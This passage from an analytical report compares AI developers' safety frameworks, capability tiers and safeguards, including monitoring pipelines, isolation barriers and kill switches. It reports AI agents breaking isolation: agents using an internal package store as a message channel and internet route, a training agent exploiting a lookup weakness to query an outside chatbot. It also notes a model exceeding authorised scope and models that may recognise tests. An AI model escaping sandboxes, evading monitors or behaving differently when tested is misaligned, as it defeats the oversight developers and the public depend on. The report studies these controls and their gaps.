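Anthropic had the highest total, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Stelling and colleagues call this score the "peer ceiling" and also calculated it for each of four areas. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the median and 100 percent a company at the median could close by reaching the peer ceiling.

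| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Share of shortfall a company could make up by copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 37% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 27% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% | 42% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 69% |

These numbers help show which commitments are missing because developers don't know how to write them and which are missing because developers haven't chosen to. Uncertainty about future models doesn't explain most of the shortfall in governance, since at least one company has already made each of those missing commitments. For safeguards, adopting commitments that other companies have already made would close less than half of the gap. Some of the remaining safeguards may be impossible to specify well today, but others may be missing because every company finds them inconvenient.

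The assessment found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Safeguards against loss of control were the least developed, and companies usually described open research questions instead. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Without that definition, outsiders can't tell whether a tier's safeguards are strong enough, even when the company lists them.

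The scores measure what companies have written, and a company could follow a vague policy carefully or ignore a detailed one. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. They also think low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores predate the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Google, so a current ranking could differ.

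### Should developers fill in the higher tiers early?

Anthropic and Google both argue that nobody can know which safeguards will suit models far more capable than today's. Google might therefore wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific measures. According to GovAI, Anthropic came to see specifying safeguards for more advanced levels as "overly rigid".

Safeguards specified early can turn out to be stricter than necessary. Anthropic's first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for models with a certain ability to copy themselves and survive without human help. By October 2024, Anthropic had decided that models at that level wouldn't need ASL-3, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. If a model had crossed the threshold sooner, Anthropic would have had to spend money on protection it later considered unnecessary. Safeguards specified early can also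 be too weak. A developer that had committed in 2025 to isolating its models could have kept that commitment in July 2026 and still had them break into another company.

A company that waits to specify a tier's safeguards has to choose them when a finished model is ready to earn money, which tempts it to define the standard as whatever it can manage in time. A change to ASL-3 shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such decisions. On 14 May 2025, the same month it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that the security standard had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all insiders working for a state, along with any employee who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

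Anthropic argued that the threats behind CBRN-3 didn't warrant protection against these people. That may be right, because a terrorist with basic training is unlikely to have an accomplice in such a position. But a company that found the original standard too difficult to meet before a launch would make the same change. The public can ask which explanation is true only because Anthropic wrote ASL-3 down beforehand and recorded the change. If a tier is unwritten, a company can make the same concession without anyone outside noticing.

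The other serious objection is that safeguards may take longer to prepare than models take to reach the next tier. Anthropic first described ASL-3 in September 2023 and first applied it 20 months later, in May 2025. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated Astra as Critical about seven months later. If the Critical safeguards had needed 20 months, OpenAI would have had to start in January 2025, before it published version 2 of its framework. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic probably didn't need all that time. But safeguards such as secure data centres and new monitoring methods can't easily be rushed, and some depend on research that may fail.

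A company can prepare without publishing its plans. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even if the company hasn't made a formal decision. This helps only if the company notices early enough that a model is nearing the threshold. If the plans are unpublished, outside researchers, suppliers and governments also have to guess what the company will need.

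The case for writing down a standard seems stronger the more freely the developer can revise it. The objection that written standards are too rigid applies mostly to detailed lists of controls that a company must follow even after they are outdated. It is much weaker against a provisional standard that the company can change publicly, giving its reasons.

### Fixing the result and leaving the method open

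A developer could avoid much of the disagreement by deciding early what the safeguards must achieve and choosing the methods later. Anthropic did roughly this for ASL-3 security. How well the approach works depends on whether anyone can test the result.

Isolation is one of the easier cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact other agents they should be isolated from. A single success shows the isolation has failed. OpenAI can replace its virtual machines or network barriers without changing the standard and repeat the test with each stronger model.

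A standard for preventing misuse is harder to set because a developer can't expect to stop every attempt. The developer could commit to a maximum success rate, but a low rate takes a lot of testing to confirm. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed, a red team would need to make about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent). Real attackers may also try methods the red team didn't think of. Even so, outsiders would learn much more from a stated rate than from "highly unlikely".

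Protection against theft by states is very hard to test, even though the required result is easy to state. No company can hire a foreign intelligence agency to attack it at full strength, and the absence of a known theft doesn't prove much, since skilled thieves leave few traces. The developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the number of independent layers of security and the results of weaker attacks. A framework that requires this result therefore also needs to name some supporting controls. RAND's report names them, but Google leaves them out.

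Misalignment is the hardest case because developers haven't agreed on what result to require. OpenAI suggests a promising test in which red-teamers train a model to be as harmful as they like and check whether the monitors catch it. Adding a required catch rate would give developers a stated result to meet. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show they can monitor a model's behaviour well enough before passing a first common threshold. Someone would still have to define "well enough", and a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test could invalidate the measurement.

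Stating the results that safeguards must achieve solves the problem of lead time only if the developer also has a deadline for choosing those results. Anthropic's abandoned promise to define the next level before training models at the current one set a sensible deadline. Anthropic objected that thresholds don't come in neat groups, but that isn't a problem if the rule applies to each domain separately. When a model reached the lower cyber threshold, the developer would have to publish the standard for the higher one. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed a Critical standard for cybersecurity by February 2026. Parts of that standard would probably have been wrong, but OpenAI would have had seven months to identify them.

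## What happened when developers reached a new tier

Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 safeguards long before it had a model that might need them, and activated them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI had written almost none for its Critical tier when GPT-6 Astra approached that tier in August 2026. Comparing the two cases gives only a rough idea of whether specifying a tier in advance helps, because the companies and the dangers differed, and OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face intrusion at the time.

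### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could release a model if it was far enough below the thresholds for the existing ASL-2 safeguards to be sufficient, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up test had confirmed that the model didn't need ASL-4. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the lower weapons threshold, so it could release the model only under the second condition.

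On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 and announced that it had activated the ASL-3 standards for both deployment and security. It had also concluded that the model didn't need ASL-4. The new deployment safeguards covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers checked prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic supplemented them with slower monitoring, a bounty for outsiders who found jailbreaks, and a process for improving the classifiers after a jailbreak was found. For security, Anthropic described more than 100 controls, including a second person's approval for access to the weights and limits on which software could run on employees' computers.

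Most of this matches the non-binding plan that Anthropic had published in October 2024, so outsiders could see that the company had built roughly what it had described. Anthropic also added a prominent control that wasn't in the plan, a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit makes them slow to steal. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy a terabyte, which gives security staff time to notice.

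Up to this point, Anthropic did what its policy required, in the required order. Its change to the security standard on 14 May, eight days before the release, is more doubtful. After the change, the standard no longer required protection against some additional insiders, including employees who could get access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic made the change by amending a footnote, called it "a minor revision", and argued that the weapons threshold didn't warrant protection against these people.

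Soon after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that Anthropic had weakened its security requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. He doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic hadn't explained how many employees had this kind of access. He also pointed out that outside criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff from stealing the weights may not be able to stop them either.

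That last argument is the most damaging, because the narrowed standard still covered criminals. Anthropic has a partial answer in its rule about a second person's approval, since one stolen account shouldn't be enough. But nobody outside the company can tell whether its security would have met the earlier standard. If it wouldn't have, Anthropic's own policy allowed it to use interim measures while it finished the work. It would have had to admit that it wasn't fully ready, but it could have left the standard unchanged.

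### What OpenAI had written about Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one sentence about what to do when a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified "safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Elsewhere, the framework calls for "extreme caution" with models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it.

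The halt rule doesn't specify whether OpenAI must stop developing only the model in question or every model like it, or what OpenAI must do if it suspects that a model is Critical but isn't sure. OpenAI also doesn't have to publish the standard or get anyone else to agree that it is strict enough.

In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. Another, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described Critical as the level at which a developer should "not train further" and ideally go back to an earlier version.

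### Astra's four weeks

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical tier, and announced this the next day. It paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and stronger encryption of the weights. Other work on Astra continued. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

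Because of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI had already paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

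OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause differ slightly. In August it gave both the intrusion and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In September it linked the pause only to the intrusion. OpenAI might well have paused even if Astra had been much less capable at hacking, so the pause is weak evidence that the Critical rule stopped anything.

OpenAI also described new isolation rules on 18 August. They required stronger sandboxes, which limit what code can reach, for programs that run code written by a model. The network controls were meant to ensure that breaking into one program or service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A shared service had been central to the July intrusion, when agents used an internal store of software packages as both a message board and a route to the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's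 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on OpenAI's safeguards.

The new monitoring had several stages:

1. Detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every token it produced.
2. If they found something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examined the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system noticing a problem.
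3. If the model had probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system paged the safety, security and research teams.
4. Those teams had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that this used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. With a fixed number of chips, adding 20 units of monitoring to every 100 units of work leaves about a sixth less capacity for the work itself. Over a year, that is like losing two months, so the monitoring could cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. (The cost varies a lot between types of work, and some of OpenAI's computing doesn't need this monitoring.)

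On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run. It had held back larger runs for future versions of Astra, so it was resuming work toward Astra's successors. Four days later, it designated Astra as Critical.

OpenAI made that designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

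In the same post, OpenAI said that safeguards for such a model had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards also had to quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

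OpenAI published some of the evidence:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused requests for forbidden cyber help that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack the surrounding systems during very hard hacking tasks | 56% | 0% |

The refusal rate is a large improvement, but 8.5 percent of the jailbreaks still worked on the model itself. If an attacker tried ten of them and each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, at least one would work 59 percent of the time. The attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring.

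The second result is harder to interpret. OpenAI based the test on the July intrusion and ran it without the safeguards used in its products. It didn't state in the post how many tests it ran. If it ran 100, a model that misbehaved 3 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing them all. Astra may also have detected that it was being tested. OpenAI planned to monitor the released model's written reasoning as an extra safeguard, but it has found this monitoring less reliable with Astra than with earlier models.

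OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own vulnerabilities.

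### Whether development halted

OpenAI's own posts make it possible to list what stopped and what continued:

| Date | Stopped or on hold | Continued or restarted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Astra activities that didn't meet the new security controls | Astra activities that did |
| 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and "a significant number" of other workloads | Some Astra training and tests, and smaller-scale training |
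| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run |
| 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |

OpenAI continued part of its development work, and for much of that time it was still writing the standard. By 18 August, it had defined stronger security requirements for its research but had only started to put them in place, and it was using smaller training runs to check whether its safeguards worked. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explained that it had held back some larger runs for longer while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment.

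In its defence, OpenAI could argue that the rule applies only once a model has reached Critical, and that until about 1 September it only suspected Astra had. By then it had a standard, so it no longer had a reason to halt. This fits the wording, but it would make the rule nearly useless, because OpenAI chooses when to decide that a model has reached Critical and could always wait until the standard was ready. It also doesn't fit a 7 August Axios report that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. That suggests OpenAI was already applying the framework, although the framework says "halt", not "slow".

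The better defence is that OpenAI applied the rule to each piece of work separately. The security controls of 7 August were a kind of standard, and work that didn't meet them had to stop. One practical reason for this approach is that researchers can't test safeguards for a very capable model without running one. A complete halt would also have stopped OpenAI's safety and alignment work, which it moved to the new environments first.

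This departed from OpenAI's published rule, which would have made the company decide what was safe enough before going any further. The partial version let OpenAI revise the requirements as it went along. The partial version also made compliance much harder for outsiders to judge, because only someone inside the company can check whether a particular workload meets a security control, whereas anyone can understand "halt further development".

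eWeek quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, as saying that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see" (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). In the step-function model, that is closer to a slope than to a step. A slope may well be the better policy, since it avoids requiring nothing new just below a threshold and a complete stop just above it. OpenAI had promised a step, though, and it hadn't written down the slope.

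### The pause in September

The safeguards that OpenAI had considered good enough to restart its largest run on 28 August failed on 20 September. An agent in training, working on an information-search task, found a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours.

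The monitors worked quickly, but the people took much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August for pausing an activity they couldn't clear. This assumes the system had treated the activity as its most serious kind of alert. The isolation also fell short of OpenAI's August goal, since one weakness was enough to let the agent contact the outside world.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October and added barriers in two independent layers. This 11-day stop was closer to the halt described in the framework than anything OpenAI had done in August. But it was triggered by a failed safeguard, not a capability threshold, and OpenAI had already placed Astra in the Critical tier.

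At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within scope, among other things. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably in the same tier as its predecessor, so again the tier can't explain why OpenAI released one and held back the other. The decision depended on how the model tended to behave, which none of OpenAI's capability thresholds measures.

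OpenAI continued to release Critical models when it thought it could control who used them. On 5 November it gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated highly severe, and that OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers in its tier for authorised hacking work. Most of the protection comes from choosing the users, because blocking the dangerous ability would make the product pointless.

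### Safeguards by stage

On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. There are four layers: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it and restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with a human response. The idea is that if one layer fails, another will prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on how it is using the model, as 日本時事新聞 sets out:

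| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public use it | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI puts three barriers around it: a sandbox with few permissions, a virtual machine, and a boundary between the whole computing cluster and the internet. If the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they automatically stop the work and alert the security team. That should remove most of the delay from September.

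OpenAI can also stop research work through a central system called Control Room. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of an order. The order takes effect in the system that runs the models, so it works even if researchers didn't build an off switch into their own programs. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too. People still have to decide when to stop a model, and Control Room doesn't speed up that decision. In September, people may have taken most of the two and a half hours to decide.

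The table's stages are based on where a model is and what it can reach, whereas the Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards as capability increases. OpenAI considers the move to internal deployment a large change in risk because the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. In the step-function model, this means the required safeguards, R, jump while capability, c, stays constant.

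OpenAI isolates models during research because, it says, alignment can't yet be relied on by itself to prevent harm there. This is in tension with its heavier reliance on alignment once a model leaves isolation and can damage much more. OpenAI does test a model's alignment and monitorability before letting it out, partly by replaying real programming sessions, and it monitors everything the model does afterwards. These precautions are worth having, but a model may learn to recognise tests of this kind.

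OpenAI gave three reasons for being strict with research models. The models haven't finished safety training, they take large numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually, and researchers sometimes use them on a much bigger scale than customers do. In one case, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open mathematical question about fluids. Releasing a model publicly can therefore be less dangerous than using it for research, but the framework's High tier requires most of its safeguards only for release.

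### The missing framework

All of this was supposed to go into a new Preparedness Framework, a rewrite that Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 28 September, a month after OpenAI restarted its own largest run, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this requirement, and it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

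OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework. It isn't among the nine entries from 7 October to 9 November in *Safety*, the company's list of safety announcements, though a revised description of how its models should behave is. The November post describes practices that OpenAI can change without breaking a commitment. Version 2 still requires OpenAI to halt at Critical, and OpenAI has released two models that it rates as Critical.

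### What writing the tier down changed

The unspecified tier was faster. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after suspecting it was Critical, while Anthropic first used ASL-3 20 months after first describing it. OpenAI could build on the cyber safeguards it had been strengthening since February. But it was also choosing the standard while a finished model awaited release, and the failure of 20 September suggests that it judged at least one part of its safeguards too generously.

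Anthropic did most of the work for ASL-3 in advance, and it announced no pause in training when Opus 4 needed those safeguards. OpenAI built much of what it needed in a hurry, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later acknowledged that its September pause had hurt it competitively, according to an account of its proposals for industry-wide limits. Much of this burden came from the Hugging Face intrusion and would have arisen without any Critical tier. Critical models are also more dangerous than the ones ASL-3 was written for, so their safeguards should take more work.

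OpenAI's earlier experience is a fairer comparison. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI published how it was strengthening its safeguards. A month later it treated ChatGPT agent as High and released it. The framework already had a list of security controls and a procedure for choosing the rest, and the transition caused no public disruption like that of August 2026. This is only one example, and it involved a different danger and a much less capable model, but it fits the idea that preparation lets a developer enter a tier without stopping.

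The clearest difference is in what outsiders could check. Greenblatt could object to Anthropic's change within days because the old and new standards were both public. Nobody could make the same complaint about Astra, because outsiders had no earlier text they could use to check whether OpenAI had dropped a requirement from its Critical standard in late August to avoid delaying the release. They could compare only the halt rule with events, and OpenAI didn't follow that rule as written.

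In neither case could outsiders check the security itself. Under pressure, OpenAI has since agreed to more outside scrutiny. California sued the company in November, alleging a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to internal models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess both alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It should be able to find out how often the monitors miss something, but until OpenAI publishes a Critical standard with pass marks, METR will have to decide how many misses are too many.

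## How developers and laws have changed the tiers

OpenAI's framework required it to halt at the Critical tier, but the company followed that rule only loosely in August 2026. Anthropic had dropped a similar promise six months earlier. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, still has capability thresholds, but reaching one no longer commits Anthropic to every safeguard it thinks the danger requires.

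### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic's earlier policies covered safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, at least in outline. Version 3.0 covers only the next level and has one threshold for AI research, close to the old AI R&D-5. Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold and the written case on misalignment that the threshold required.

The biggest change in version 3.0 is that Anthropic no longer describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. GovAI explains that the earlier wording implied the company would stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

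The remaining requirements are in two lists. The first contains what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping at least its ASL-3 protections on models that reach the weapons thresholds. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, including security at RAND's SL4 and, at certain thresholds, a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to "strive to advance" these recommendations but does not commit to following them alone.

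In the step-function model, the first list is S, the safeguards the framework requires, and the second is Anthropic's public estimate of R, the safeguards that models need. Under the earlier policies the two were supposed to match, because Anthropic promised to do whatever it thought necessary. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can admit that S is below R and continue anyway. This version partly departs from the step model because S barely rises above ASL-3, even though R still rises at each threshold.

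### The argument over the pause

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on every frontier developer, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that burdensome consequences had discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold.

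Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself.

GovAI agrees about the collective action problem but thinks Anthropic should have corrected that impression. Some people now trust Anthropic's other commitments less. Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may treat the change as permission to weaken their own, without adding anything in return.

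The pause commitment was useful even if Anthropic was unlikely to act on it. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have visibly broken a promise and drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. A pause would have been strong evidence that the company took the danger seriously. GovAI doubts that reporting unacceptable risk and then releasing the model anyway would draw the same scrutiny.

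GovAI still prefers the new policy to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and honoured it, the company would have fallen behind. If it had kept the commitment but used an exception to escape it, it would have had a reason to argue that each release added only a little risk, even when that wasn't true. Dropping the commitment openly was at least honest. GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", but became more positive after it studied what Anthropic had added. GovAI thinks the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies respond.

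That seems fair, although being honest about a weak commitment doesn't strengthen it. GovAI also suggests some promises that Anthropic could easily have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. The collective action problem doesn't explain why those are missing, because neither would have weakened the company's competitive position much.

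### Reports and goals in place of tiers

Anthropic added two documents to make up for what it removed. One is a regular Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models and explains why Anthropic decided to proceed with them. The report covers all public models, along with internal ones that could pose significantly more risk. It estimates the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is how much Anthropic's models add to existing danger. If the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

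Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a long section on misalignment, which makes these claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

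These are close to the arguments that Clymer and colleagues call inability, trustworthiness and control. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, an early and modest form of what they call deference. So the report serves much of the same purpose as the written case that version 3.0 removed.

The verbal probabilities are consistent with a wide range of risks. Suppose "very unlikely" means 2 percent and "somewhat likely" means that the safeguards work 60 percent of the time. Then there is a 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8 percent chance that a model has the hidden misalignment and the safeguards wouldn't stop a catastrophe. If "very unlikely" instead means 0.1 percent, the chance is 0.04 percent, which is 20 times lower. A reader could find one of these numbers acceptable and the other alarming. Anthropic also says the assessment is limited because abilities and tendencies might change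 suddenly with scale. If they did, a report on the current models would be a poor guide to the next ones.

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it, but they aren't binding.

One of the goals, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined, and Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could achieve this by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and met the goal on 6 October.

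Anthropic wrote this goal well, because it stated a result, left the method open and set a deadline. But it also chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

Roadmap goals are also tied to dates rather than capabilities, so if models improve faster than expected, Anthropic can introduce a safeguard on schedule and still be too late. Under the old policy's capability tiers, faster progress would have triggered the requirement earlier, and Anthropic would have had to wait until the safeguard was ready.

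### Requirements that depend on rivals

Several frameworks let a developer lower its requirements when a competitor doesn't meet them. GovAI traces how Anthropic's version of this clause broadened:

| Policy | What could lower the requirements | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe | AI must be helpful in defending against it |
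| Anthropic, from 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic would invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards | Overall risk must not rise meaningfully; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor |

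These clauses make the required safeguards a function S(c, r) of both the model's capability, c, and the strength of rivals' safeguards, r. The same model could need strict protection in March and much less in April if another company released a model with weaker safeguards in between.

Whether this is reasonable depends on the kind of harm. If terrorists can already get dangerous biology advice from a rival's unprotected model, a second unprotected model gives them little more, so Anthropic or OpenAI could plausibly argue that matching the rival adds almost no risk.

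Misalignment is different because a rival's dangerous model doesn't make anyone else's model safer. If two companies each run a system with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent, nearly double the risk from one. So a competitor's carelessness is a much weaker excuse for relaxing safeguards against misalignment than against misuse.

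Under Version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards than before and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The earlier policy started with strong safeguards and allowed Anthropic to weaken them if rivals didn't match them.

Imagine two developers, each willing to use strong safeguards as long as the other does. If both follow the old rule, they start strong, and neither has grounds to weaken. If both follow the new rule, they start weak and wait for each other. Their preferences are identical in the two cases, but the starting point determines where they end up. (If one of them won't use strong safeguards under any circumstances, both rules lead to the same place.)

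Anthropic could act before the whole industry does in two cases. The first is when a competitor adopts more effective safeguards, which Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match if it can do so at similar cost. The second is when Anthropic has a clear lead. This may seldom happen, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law or an industry agreement could get all developers to act at once, and GovAI argued that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

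### The threshold that Anthropic met

Anthropic revised the policy twice in April and again in May. Version 3.1 clarified the AI research threshold and made explicit that the company remained free to pause development even when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons and changed how Anthropic reports on individual models between Risk Reports. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July. The August Risk Report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

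That threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress, became important in the autumn, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording in the company's filings. An amended prospectus stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a second amendment, on 10 November, stated that Anthropic had met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model didn't meet the threshold.

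The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But they show how far this threshold has moved from the original idea of testing a model and then assigning it to a tier.

An outside review suggests that the declaration may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) used a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it hadn't always noticed accelerations immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

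Under the 2025 policy, reaching the roughly equivalent threshold would have required at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic would have had to either finish writing that standard and meet it, hold back the models, or invoke its clause about competitors. Under the current policy, it mainly has to pursue its Roadmap goals and accept outside review of heavily redacted reports.

The lighter consequences probably made the declaration easier. UA.News also reports that Anthropic was considering another update to keep humans in control of model development, because it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful oversight. With that update, Anthropic would have written an important safeguard for the threshold after reaching it, as OpenAI did with Critical.

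### One scale for every danger

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed replacing each company's private tiers with shared ones. Pachocki, its chief scientist, wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, with more limits to follow. They would also agree on what they must achieve before passing the first limit, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

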